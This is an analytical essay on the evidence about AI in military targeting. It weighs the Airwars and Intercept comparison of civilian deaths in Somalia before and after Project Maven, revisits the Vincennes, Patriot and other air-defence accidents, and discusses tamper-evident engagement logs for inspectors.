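
*Military Review* had the highest figure among the American sources, at 10%. The figure for DARPA's news was 8%, but it is based on only 13 documents in 2026 and its interval starts at zero. White House science policy releases and AI-related entries in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, showed no signal. In China, the figures were 13% for the internet regulator and 11% for the science ministry.

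The 2021 baseline is a strength, because a detector that misclassified official prose as AI writing would have flagged the older documents too. It doesn't rule out that people have since begun to write more like chatbots. An average of 10% could mean either that AI wrote one essay in ten or that it wrote a tenth of every essay. Atkinson and O'Bryan disclose that Pangram's maker helped fund the study, and there are few independent tests of the detector on Chinese text.

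Detecting AI-written text cannot show how militaries choose targets. Officers and researchers write the essays in *Military Review*, and their use of a chatbot to polish an article is not evidence of how a command picks targets. Recognition models produce boxes and coordinates, so there is no prose for a detector to examine, and the files on individual targets are secret. If a military released several years of its written target assessments, a detector might show when language models began to draft them. It still would not show whether a model had chosen the targets, because an analyst could have chosen a target and asked a model to write up the reasons, or accepted a model's suggestion and written the reasons by hand.

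### Reporters' access to the Pentagon

The Pentagon has made insider accounts harder to obtain. In October 2025 it required journalists who wanted to keep their building passes to acknowledge new rules. Under the rules, officials could treat a reporter who sought unauthorised information as a security risk, even if the information was unclassified. Nearly all major American news organisations refused and handed in their passes.

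The rules' effect on knowledge of Maven is uncertain because nobody can count the stories that reporters would otherwise have written. Reporters can still meet sources elsewhere, and accounts of the school strike and of Claude's role in the war appeared after the rules took effect. CSIS finds that the government and its contractors now share more about MSS than ever, partly through video demonstrations and a recent book by the journalist Katrina Manson, who interviewed many of the people involved.

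Giving more presentations does not make up for officials taking fewer questions. The AP learned something from the Israeli spokesperson because its reporters could ask a follow-up question after the first denial. Stanley demonstrated MSS to an audience at its manufacturer's conference, and Cooper first promised in a recorded video that humans would make the final decisions, so nobody could ask him how long those decisions took.

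## Civilian casualty records before and after AI entered US targeting in Somalia

Supporters of Project Maven have long argued that better software would spare civilians. In 2021 an American drone strike that did not use Maven killed ten civilians in Kabul. A member of the Maven team later wrote that those people would be alive if Google's resistance had not delayed the project, according to Kraus (2026) in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Katrina Manson's book on Maven.

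Casualty records let outsiders test such claims without seeing the software. On 18 November 2026, the news site The Intercept and the monitoring group Airwars, which records civilian deaths in military strikes, published a comparison of American strikes in Somalia before and after Maven's introduction. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that civilian deaths increased and that there is no evidence that the AI reduced harm or made targeting more accurate.

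Shabibi took the date of Maven's arrival from Manson's reporting. The version on Airwars' site, *Maven's dawn* (2026), places the arrival in December 2017 at Baledogle, an airbase where American special forces were stationed. Maven's developers had first trained the software on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia. Shabibi compared the two years before December 2017 with the two years after it.

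### From a local report to a casualty figure

US Africa Command (AFRICOM) announces almost all of its airstrikes in Somalia, usually by press release, but the CIA neither confirms nor denies its own. Airwars therefore also collects claims for its database from Somali news sites, social media, photographs, other organisations and documents released under freedom of information law. *Back Again How Airborne Strikes Against al Shabaab Further U.S. Imperialism* (2023) drew 329 likely American strikes from this database, of which AFRICOM had claimed 245. For the other 84, someone other than AFRICOM judged that the aircraft was American.

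Airwars' *Methodology* explains how its researchers grade each event twice. They first grade responsibility for the strike as declared, likely, contested or claimed by a single source. They then grade the reported harm to civilians. A case is "confirmed" if the attacker accepts responsibility, "fair" if at least two credible sources report the harm and a strike probably happened nearby, and "weak" if only one source reports the harm. Researchers mark a case "contested" when sources disagree and "discounted" when the dead were probably fighters or someone else was responsible.

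A strike near the town of El Buur on 1 April 2018, four months after Maven's arrival, shows why local sources are needed. AFRICOM announced that it had killed five "terrorists", and the Somali press immediately disputed this. A year later the command admitted that the dead included a woman and a child, Luul Dahir Mohamed, aged 22, and her four-year-old daughter Mariam. The Intercept (2019) obtained a document showing that AFRICOM had tracked 14 allegations of civilian casualties in Somalia in 2018 and judged two of them credible.

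Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* counts 91 to 167 civilian deaths since 2007 in cases graded confirmed or fair, and 244 to 407 if all allegations are included. The US military admits five. Shabibi's minimum for four of those years is 104, which is higher than Airwars' lower figure of 91 for the whole period, so Shabibi's study probably includes weak or contested cases. Including them is defensible for a comparison over time if Airwars treated both periods alike, but the 104 deaths are less certain than "minimum" suggests.

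### The increase and how to measure it

Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the study's figures, from which readers can calculate the deaths per strike.

| Measure | Two years before | Two years after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 | 2.4 times as many |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 | 3.2 times as many |
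| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | up by about a third |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 | up by over 40% |

Most of the additional deaths came from the additional strikes. If the rate had stayed at 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people, which accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 reflect the higher rate, and one or two strikes with heavy casualties could account for them.

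The change in the share of harmful strikes could also be due to chance. The fractions correspond to roughly 9 of 64 strikes and 31 of 153. If the underlying risk had not changed, a gap at least that wide would still occur by chance about a quarter of the time.

These measures can move in different directions. In an invented example, 100 strikes kill 40 civilians, all in 10 of the strikes. In the next period, 200 strikes kill 60 civilians in 30 of the strikes. Total deaths have risen by half, and the share of strikes that harm civilians has risen from 10% to 15%, but deaths per strike have fallen from 0.4 to 0.3. A military and a human rights group could use different measures to make opposite claims about whether the strikes had become less deadly for civilians, and both could be truthful.

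According to Garowe Online's *Under Trump, US military Ops in Somalia caused mass civilian deaths*, Airwars counted 276 strikes and ground operations in Donald Trump's first term, with at least 134 alleged civilian deaths. It counted 67 under George W. Bush and Barack Obama, with at least 59 alleged deaths. Total alleged deaths more than doubled, but deaths per action fell by about 45%. Maven was in Somalia for most of Trump's term, so someone defending the software could use this baseline to report an improvement. That comparison would be no better evidence of what the software did than Shabibi's.

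Palantir answered questions from Airwars and The Intercept with a general statement that called Maven's technology "critical to both deterrence, the avoidance of wars, and the protection of civilians". As Bot Mutiny relays it, the statement does not dispute the figures for Somalia. The article contains no response from the Pentagon.

### What else changed

A before-and-after comparison can show that harm increased, but attributing the increase to AI requires assuming that nothing else relevant changed, or correcting for whatever did. The investigation acknowledges that a great deal changed in Somalia. It also calls establishing AI's role from a large sample of cases "nigh impossible" because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI.

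The most obvious alternative explanation is a change in the rules. In March 2017 Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, commanders had needed near certainty that the target was present and that the strike would not harm civilians. The administration also let lower-ranking officers approve strikes, and the military came to rely more on private contractors. Any of these changes could have increased both the number of strikes and the risk to civilians in each, with or without Maven. The Intercept (2025) reports that attacks in Somalia tripled after Trump relaxed the targeting principles, and it attributes none of the increase to software.

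The rule change came about eight months before the software, so the "before" period already includes some strikes under the looser rules, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. Airwars has a date for every strike and could improve the comparison by using three periods: before March 2017, from then to December 2017, and afterwards. If deaths per strike jumped after March and stayed level after December, the rules would be a better explanation than the software. However, the middle period is short, so a few strikes could determine the result.

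Looser rules can also change the kind of target. A strike on one known commander in a vehicle carries different risks from a strike on a camp. In *Death From Above*, Brian Castner of Amnesty International told The Nation that AFRICOM sometimes claimed as many as 100 dead "terrorists" in a single strike. If large groups became more common targets after 2017, deaths per strike could rise without any increase in mistakes by analysts or software.

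The people choosing targets may have been less careful too. The Continent's *A US drone killed a Somali mother and her daughter* quotes a drone pilot and analyst who served in Somalia in 2018 as saying there was "almost no quality control on the vetting of the strikes". He compared this unfavourably with his experience in Afghanistan. His account is anonymous and only one person's, but it describes a human cause for the same result.

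Fuller reporting is another possibility. In 2019 Airwars took over the Somalia records of the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British non-profit newsroom, and spent nine months reviewing them with many more local sources. The minimum estimate of civilian deaths since 2007 rose from 10 to 71. Much of this rise presumably reflects better research and different standards rather than new deaths. The reviewers also rechecked the older strikes, which will have reduced the imbalance between the two periods, but they could not recover deleted posts or make up for interviews that nobody had conducted at the time.

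Amnesty's work shows how much the count of civilian deaths depends on whether someone investigates. Its researchers interviewed about 150 people and found 14 civilian deaths in five strikes, all in one region, although AFRICOM maintained that the dead were militants. The Intercept (2019) reports that at least 76 other strikes in the period went unexamined. More investigations after 2017 would have raised the count for that period. But reporting gaps can also hide an increase. If the earlier records omit undeclared strikes that made no news because they hurt nobody, the true rate of harm before Maven was lower than the study's figure and the rise was steeper.

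### The software's uncertain first months

Crews may not have begun to rely on Maven until some time after it arrived. Special operations personnel in Somalia at first found it useless and disconnected it, according to Kraus. With a contractor's help, they later found that it could sometimes spot people and vehicles, though more than half of its detections were wrong.

A late start matters because unassisted strikes in the "after" period make any effect of Maven harder to detect. Suppose, hypothetically, that crews used Maven in 15 of the 153 strikes and that it doubled the expected deaths in each. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, it would have added about six deaths to a total that rose by 54. If it had instead halved the deaths in those 15 strikes, it would have saved about three people. Neither change would be detectable in the totals.

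The study found no sign in these records that AI reduced harm, which is a fair objection to claims that the benefit is established, but the records do not show that AI failed to reduce harm in the strikes where crews used it. The Intercept's headline pairs the arrival of AI with the rise in deaths, which suggests a stronger conclusion than the article's caveats allow.

### What a better test would need

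A list of the strikes that used Maven would help most, because researchers could then compare strikes with and without it in the same months and under the same rules. They would still have to check whether crews reserved the software for difficult cases, such as vehicles in crowded places.

The US military may not have a list of the strikes in which AI helped identify targets. A strike in Iraq in February 2024 killed a 20-year-old student, Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, and the Pentagon later accepted that it had killed a civilian. The chief technology officer of US Central Command had said that Maven helped identify targets for that night's strikes. In Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), a spokesperson first says that nothing indicates AI played a part in the targeting, but then undermines that answer by saying the command has "no way of knowing" whether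 this strike was among those the officer meant.

A comparison theatre, meaning a similar campaign without the software, could help separate Maven from the change in rules. The calculation would be:

estimated effect = change in the place with the software − change in the place without it

In Somalia, deaths per strike rose by 0.13. If they rose by a hypothetical 0.15 in a campaign with the same new rules but no Maven, the estimated effect of the software would be a reduction of 0.02. The estimate is valid only if the two campaigns would have followed the same trend without Maven. Yemen and Libya are possible comparisons, but researchers would first need to establish that nobody used Maven there. Amnesty also counted fewer American strikes in those two countries combined than in Somalia, according to AFP's *Civilian deaths mount as US drone strikes in Somalia escalate* (2019), so the results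 would be imprecise.

Strike assessments could explain individual failures. The military's review of the El Buur attack, released under freedom of information law, shows that the analysts disagreed about who was in the vehicle and how many people they saw. Rainforest Journalism Fund's *Civilians Killed by U.S. Drone Strike in Somalia* (2023) reports that they felt pressure to strike "as quickly as possible". The investigator nevertheless concluded that the attack complied with the rules of engagement, according to the Mail & Guardian. The review is far more informative about human judgement than a death toll. But Airwars has read hundreds of American civilian harm assessments and found that they do not examine the technology behind the choice of target. Releasing more assessments would help show AI's role only if investigators began to record its use.

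New comparisons are becoming harder to make. DeCamp (2026) reports in *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* that AFRICOM has announced at least 104 strikes in Somalia in 2026, but stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025. Researchers can still count the declared strikes, but they no longer get official casualty figures for them.

### From outcomes to the operator

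Even if Maven did cause the rise in deaths, casualty records could not show how, because different problems could lead to the same 79 deaths. The software might have drawn attention to more vehicles, so that commanders attacked more often. It might have mislabelled civilians' vehicles, or analysts might have checked less because they trusted it. Each problem would need a different remedy, such as stricter limits on strikes, better models or more time for review.

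The investigation gives more detail about the people involved in an attack in Syria. In October 2019, American special forces were raiding the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the village of Barisha when Maven detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack. A farm labourer named Barakat lost an arm, and the two friends driving him home from work died. The military rejected his claim that it had harmed civilians and never released the results of a second review.

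The software probably made a difference here, because the vehicle was unlikely to be attacked if nobody had noticed it. The software correctly detected a vehicle, but the sequence of events suggests that a person made the fatal judgement that the people inside were a threat. A casualty database would record the same two deaths whether the commander had watched the vehicle for several minutes or ordered the attack as soon as the software marked it.

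## Accident inquiries that opened the weapon's own records

Casualty records do not show what the crew saw and did before an attack. After a few accidents, investigators have reconstructed this from the weapon's own data, recordings of radio calls and interviews with the crew. Their reports are the closest outsiders can come to checking official accounts. One of the most detailed was written in 1988, after the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655, an Airbus bound for Dubai, on 3 July, killing all 290 people on board. The cruiser was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz at the time, and its crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter.

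### The Pentagon's account and the ship's tapes

Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, briefed reporters the same day. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Downs Iran Airliner; 290 Dead* (1988) reported his account, and The MacNeil/Lehrer NewsHour broadcast part of the briefing. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) gives the findings of an inquiry led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty. His team had the data tapes from Aegis, the combat system that links the ship's radar, computers and missiles. The tapes recorded each aircraft's track second by second and the buttons operators pressed.

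| | Crowe's account, 3 July | The inquiry's records |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude when hit | 7,000 to 9,000 feet | 13,500 feet |
| Flight path | Descending | Climbing until the missiles hit |
| Speed | About 450 knots | About 380 knots |
| Course | Straight at the ship | Towards the ship at first, then slightly to one side |
| Air corridor | Outside it | Inside it, 3.37 nautical miles from the centre line |
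| Identification code | "Electronic indications" of an F-14 | Civilian code only |
| Radio warnings | Seven | Nine, including one from another ship |

The entry on course follows from the recorded bearings. When the missiles left the ship, the airliner was 10 nautical miles away and its course was about 21 degrees off the direct line to the ship. Without a turn, it would have passed about 10 × sin 21°, or 3.6 nautical miles, from the ship's position at launch. But its bearing had hardly changed for the first four minutes, so Crowe was more accurate on this point than on most others.

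The mistake about the corridor seems to have arisen after the crew's reports left the ship. Will Rogers, the captain of the Vincennes, thought the aircraft was three or four miles off the corridor's centre line, which he considered unusual for an airliner. One of the ship's large displays showed the 20-mile-wide corridor as a single line. "Off the line" may have become "outside the corridor" as the reports were passed to the Pentagon. Outsiders could have caught this error by comparing the crash site with an aviation chart.

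The Pentagon passed on the crew's mistakes about the aircraft's altitude, descent and speed. The crew had reported it at 7,800 feet, descending at 445 knots. The tapes suggest that the altitude came from the falling wreck, which passed through about 7,800 feet some 33 seconds after the missiles struck. Several crew members nevertheless remembered seeing roughly that altitude at or before launch. One of them told the inquiry, "That, I haven't been able to get out of my mind".

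On 4 July President Reagan repeated the first account, calling the attack an understandable accident partly because the plane "began lowering its altitude". That evening Iran's ambassador to the United Nations, Mohammad Mahallati, told The MacNeil/Lehrer NewsHour that the airliner had stayed in its corridor and had not descended. He was right on both points, though he wrongly denied that the ship had sent warnings, and the inquiry rejected his claim that the attack was deliberate. Anyone who dismissed everything he said because of his obvious motive would have rejected an accurate description of the flight.

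Within about a week, Pentagon officials acknowledged that another navy ship had put the jet's altitude at 12,000 feet or higher, according to Stars and Stripes (1988). The full correction came with the report in August. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* then listed four major points on which Crowe had been wrong.

### Mistakes inside the control room

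According to the transcript in the Los Angeles Times' *Crowe*, Crowe refused at the briefing to explain the "electronic indications", saying they were classified. The indications came from a device that interrogates aircraft by radio and displays the identification code they send back. An operator pointed it at the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iranian fighters also used. He had to adjust the device's range setting by hand to follow the airliner, but did not do so for almost 90 seconds. The device probably picked up the code of a military aircraft on the ground, which he attributed to the airliner. Another sailor then labelled the track "F-14" on a large display.

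The reports of a descent are harder to explain. They came mainly from the tactical information coordinator, whose console showed the correct, rising altitude. The inquiry suggests he may have confused range with altitude. Or, once convinced he was tracking a fighter, he may have unconsciously made the data fit that belief, which the navy's medical experts called "scenario fulfillment". Rogers's air-defence adviser passed the reports on without checking the readout in front of him.

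Puscas's explanation that a badly designed display misled the crew is therefore only partly right. The large screens that Rogers and his advisers used could not show altitude in real time, and Crowe later recommended that the navy look into marking tracks on them as "ascending" or "descending". But the consoles showed the correct altitude, and the officers trusted what their colleagues told them instead.

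They also had a chance to reconsider when one officer jumped up and told Rogers that the aircraft was possibly commercial. Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge this. The captain of the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, noted the same aircraft's altitude as 11,000 feet and judged it to be no threat.

The tapes show that some operators handled the system poorly. The officer coordinating air defence pressed "engage" four times, and each time the system prompted him to select a weapon. Another operator asked more than 20 times for a radar to guide the missiles before his request went through. This fumbling did not cause the mistaken identification, but it would be unlikely to appear in a brochure or a witness's account.

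Photographs and film could not have revealed any of these mistakes in the control room. A picture of the large screens might have shown the label "F-14" but no altitude. Haze hid the airliner from the deck until the missiles hit. The most useful film would have been a recording, with sound, of the coordinator's console, showing the airliner's altitude rising as he announced that it was falling.

Even the tapes did not settle whether the false reports of a descent were decisive. General George Crist, the regional commander, thought the last one "may have been pivotal". Crowe, who had read the same findings, thought it unlikely to have been decisive, given the other signs of danger and the lack of time. A log can show what was on a screen and when someone pressed a button, but not how much weight the captain gave each piece of information.

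### Accidents involving four air defence systems

*Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) compares the Vincennes accident with accidents involving three other systems. Bode and Watts also use their catalogue of air defence systems, but most of their evidence about what operators do comes from the accidents.

| Accident | Time to decide | Information | Trust in the system |
|---|---|---|---|
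| Aegis, Iran Air 655, 1988 | 3 minutes 40 seconds after the captain learned of the possible threat | Correct on the consoles, wrong in spoken reports | Officers relied on colleagues over the readouts |
| Patriot, RAF Tornado, 2003 | About a minute | Software had classified the aircraft as a missile | Crew had been trained to trust it |
| Buk, Malaysia Airlines MH17, 2014 | Not established | Launcher apparently worked without its command and radar vehicles | Not established |
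| Tor-M1, Ukraine International Airlines PS752, 2020 | About ten seconds | Crew expected cruise missiles and could not reach superiors | Unclear |

The Patriot case has the best evidence after the Vincennes. On 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both crew members. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the battery's computer was programmed to recognise many kinds of anti-radiation missile, which home in on radars, using criteria so broad that a descending Tornado met them. The battery's crew saw the symbol for such a missile coming straight at them.

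The battery crew interrogated the aircraft and got no answer. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably lost power without alerting the aircrew, and the battery had not loaded the codes for a second, simpler identification signal. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew could not see the wider air picture. They had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Investigators concluded that if they had held fire a little longer, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

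On 2 April Patriots shot down an American F-18, killing its pilot. Between the two accidents, another battery locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired at it. Bode and Watts cite a figure of 11 Patriot engagements in the war, so the two friendly aircraft shot down made up 18% of them. The other nine were presumably the Iraqi missiles that officials counted as successful engagements.

There is much less evidence about the other two accidents. The Dutch Safety Board identified the Buk as the weapon that killed 298 people on flight MH17, partly from warhead fragments, but this does not show what the Buk's crew saw or which mode they used. Bode and Watts quote a weapons expert who told the press that the process is "all automatic after the launch starts". This describes the missile's flight after someone has decided to fire, so it is poor evidence that software chose the target.

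Much of the account of PS752, the airliner that Iranian forces shot down near Tehran with 176 people on board, comes from an Iranian commander. He said the air defence crew had been told to expect cruise missiles and had tried to get permission to fire. Iran's civil aviation investigators reported that the crew had not realigned the unit after moving it, so the airliner seemed to approach from the wrong direction. Bode and Watts reasonably infer that a person chose to fire, because an airliner flies so differently from a cruise missile that the software should not have confused the two.

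Their account of the Vincennes contains two slips. They put the decision to fire at 10:51, when the crew had declared the aircraft hostile, but Rogers turned the firing key three minutes later. They also write in one passage that the system correctly displayed the airliner as *descending*. It correctly showed the airliner climbing, as they say elsewhere, and this is the most important fact about the system's performance.

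During the flight the airliner's track number changed from 4474 to 4131, and the system later gave the old number to an American warplane far away. Bode and Watts think this helped to confuse the crew, and they may be right, although the inquiry seems to contradict them. The inquiry concluded that no mix-up of tracks had occurred, but it meant that no two aircraft had carried the number 4131 at once. Its timeline shows an operator on the Vincennes calling up track 4474 for five seconds, about two minutes before launch. The aircraft with that number was flying at 448 knots, close to the speed in the ship's first report. This could be a coincidence, and the timeline does not show that he passed the figure on.

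### Whether a smaller human role has become accepted

Bode and Watts conclude that decades of automation have reduced operators to a role that is minimal but impossibly complex, because they do little while the system works but have to understand at once when it fails. They believe states have tacitly accepted this as normal without debating it. They argue that meaningful control would require operators to understand how the system picks targets, know the situation around them, and be able to question what the system proposes.

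Their best evidence that states accept less than this is how the United States applies its own law. Since 1987 a statute has required an "affirmative human decision" before a missile defence system uses lethal force. John Hawley, an army psychologist who spent years studying the Patriot missile system, writes that the army can satisfy this requirement with little more than "a warm body" at the control station.

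Some evidence also goes against the conclusion. The navy spent seven years on research after 1988 and redesigned parts of the Aegis displays. After the 2003 accidents, Patriot crews needed specific permission from an air force authority before firing. Bode and Watts mention both changes but regard such measures as tactical adjustments. The permission requirement was more than a tactical adjustment, because it added a human decision even though this made the Patriot too slow to use against ballistic missiles.

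The list of common problems includes having only a few seconds to decide. That fits the Tor case but not the two best-documented ones. The crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute, and Rogers had more than three. Both crews had time for at least one more check, but neither made one that exposed the mistake. More time would not have helped much without better information and a habit of doubting it.

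The Vincennes also fits poorly with the argument about trust in machines. Investigators thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data. *When the World's at Stake*, a War on the Rocks essay, argues that people in the loop sometimes make a weapon work less well, and gives ship self-defence as an example. But Aegis could not identify aircraft types, and crews had standing orders to label every track from Iran "unknown assumed enemy". Software that followed those orders might also have shot down the airliner.

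Accidents are also an unrepresentative sample of what operators do. If crews checked their targets carefully 99 times out of 100, a collection of disasters would still consist mostly of the remaining cases. The inquiry put civilian traffic over the Persian Gulf at more than 1,000 flights a week. The Vincennes had been there since late May, so roughly 5,000 airliners had crossed the region without the ship shooting one down, though many never came near it. This shows that such disasters were rare, but not that control was otherwise good, because a crew that ignores its screens will also have no accident if nothing goes wrong. To learn what operators normally do, researchers would need records of uneventful days.

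The choice of which accidents to investigate introduces a further bias. If an automated weapon shoots down an airliner or a friendly jet, someone will demand an explanation, because the airliner has a passenger list and the jet belongs to an air force. If the weapon hits a farmer's truck, there may be no inquiry.

The officials who run and review an inquiry can have a stake in its findings. Fogarty worked for Crist, who commanded the American forces involved and had ordered the investigation. Crist's endorsement then went to Crowe, who had given the inaccurate first account. Fogarty wrote that Iran "must share the responsibility", while Crowe assigned it the principal responsibility. The defence secretary approved the report and ordered an officer's censure withdrawn, according to a memo in another official copy of the report. A heading in an oral history by American diplomats, published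 by ADST, describes the government as "in full damage-control mode".

Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reports that navy leaders had feared for Aegis before leaked findings blamed the crew. Because Aegis was an expensive product, the finding that it worked well was convenient for the navy. The finding is still credible because the inquiry checked the tapes against data from the Sides, and the report prints enough of the timeline for readers to compare testimony with recordings. The British investigators could similarly have blamed only the Americans, but they also faulted the identification equipment on their own aircraft and British instructions to aircrews.

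The published versions leave out much of what an outsider would want. The Vincennes report blacks out most of the names, some of the intelligence and part of the rule for deciding that an aircraft was commercial, so readers cannot fully judge whether the crew applied that rule sensibly. The investigators also lacked the airliner's flight recorder, which they had requested from Iran through diplomatic channels. For the Tornado, the public has the Ministry of Defence's six-page *Military aircraft accident summary*, which describes itself as written in non-technical language for non-specialists.

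### Engagement logs for inspectors

Bode and Watts want governments to open their operating practices to scrutiny, but they don't explain how anyone would verify what governments disclose. In 2013, the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a method in which armed forces would keep a protected record of each engagement, which inspectors could later check for alterations.

In a practical version, the control station would record the sensor data, the operator's screen, the software's classification of the target, every command and the crew's conversation, all with synchronised times. The military would keep this log encrypted and send an outside body only the log's hash, or digital fingerprint. After an incident, inspectors would ask for the relevant minutes, compare the hash and study the log in confidence. They could publish answers to a few agreed questions, such as whether a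 person approved the attack, how long that person had and what was on the screen.

A matching hash proves only that the file has not changed since the military sent the hash. It does not prove that the recorder was on, that its data were accurate or that the military logged every engagement. Including each log's hash in the next log would make a missing log easier to notice. Inspectors could also compare the number of logs with the number of missiles used.

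The recording part of this method is feasible for a large system, since the USS Vincennes did most of it in 1988. With access to the ship's tapes, inspectors could have corrected the early claims about the airliner's altitude and air corridor long before the Pentagon published its report, nearly seven weeks after the attack. The method works less well for small drones, because the control station may lose the link before impact and a recorder on board may be destroyed or captured.

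The main military objection to opening these logs is secrecy. A log could show an enemy a radar's range, the signals it fails to detect and when crews are allowed to fire. The deletions in the Vincennes report suggest that the concern is genuine. Limiting inspectors to a short stretch of the log would reduce the risk, but even a few minutes may be enough to expose a weakness. Commanders may also worry that crews will hesitate or speak less freely if prosecutors might later hear the recordings. Recorders can also raise technical concerns, as they did with the Patriot in 1991.

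It is also hard to decide who can demand a log. The military that fired can refuse in the cases that matter most if its consent is required, but an enemy could use false allegations to collect intelligence if any accuser can demand a log at will. A panel of inspectors acceptable to both sides might filter the requests, but states would first have to give it that power.

No state was publicly known to have adopted such a scheme by early December 2026. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires traceable feedback for operators but does not give outsiders a right to see the records. The members of the UN weapons convention had only just agreed to draft an instrument, so states did not yet have a treaty body to send the hashes to.
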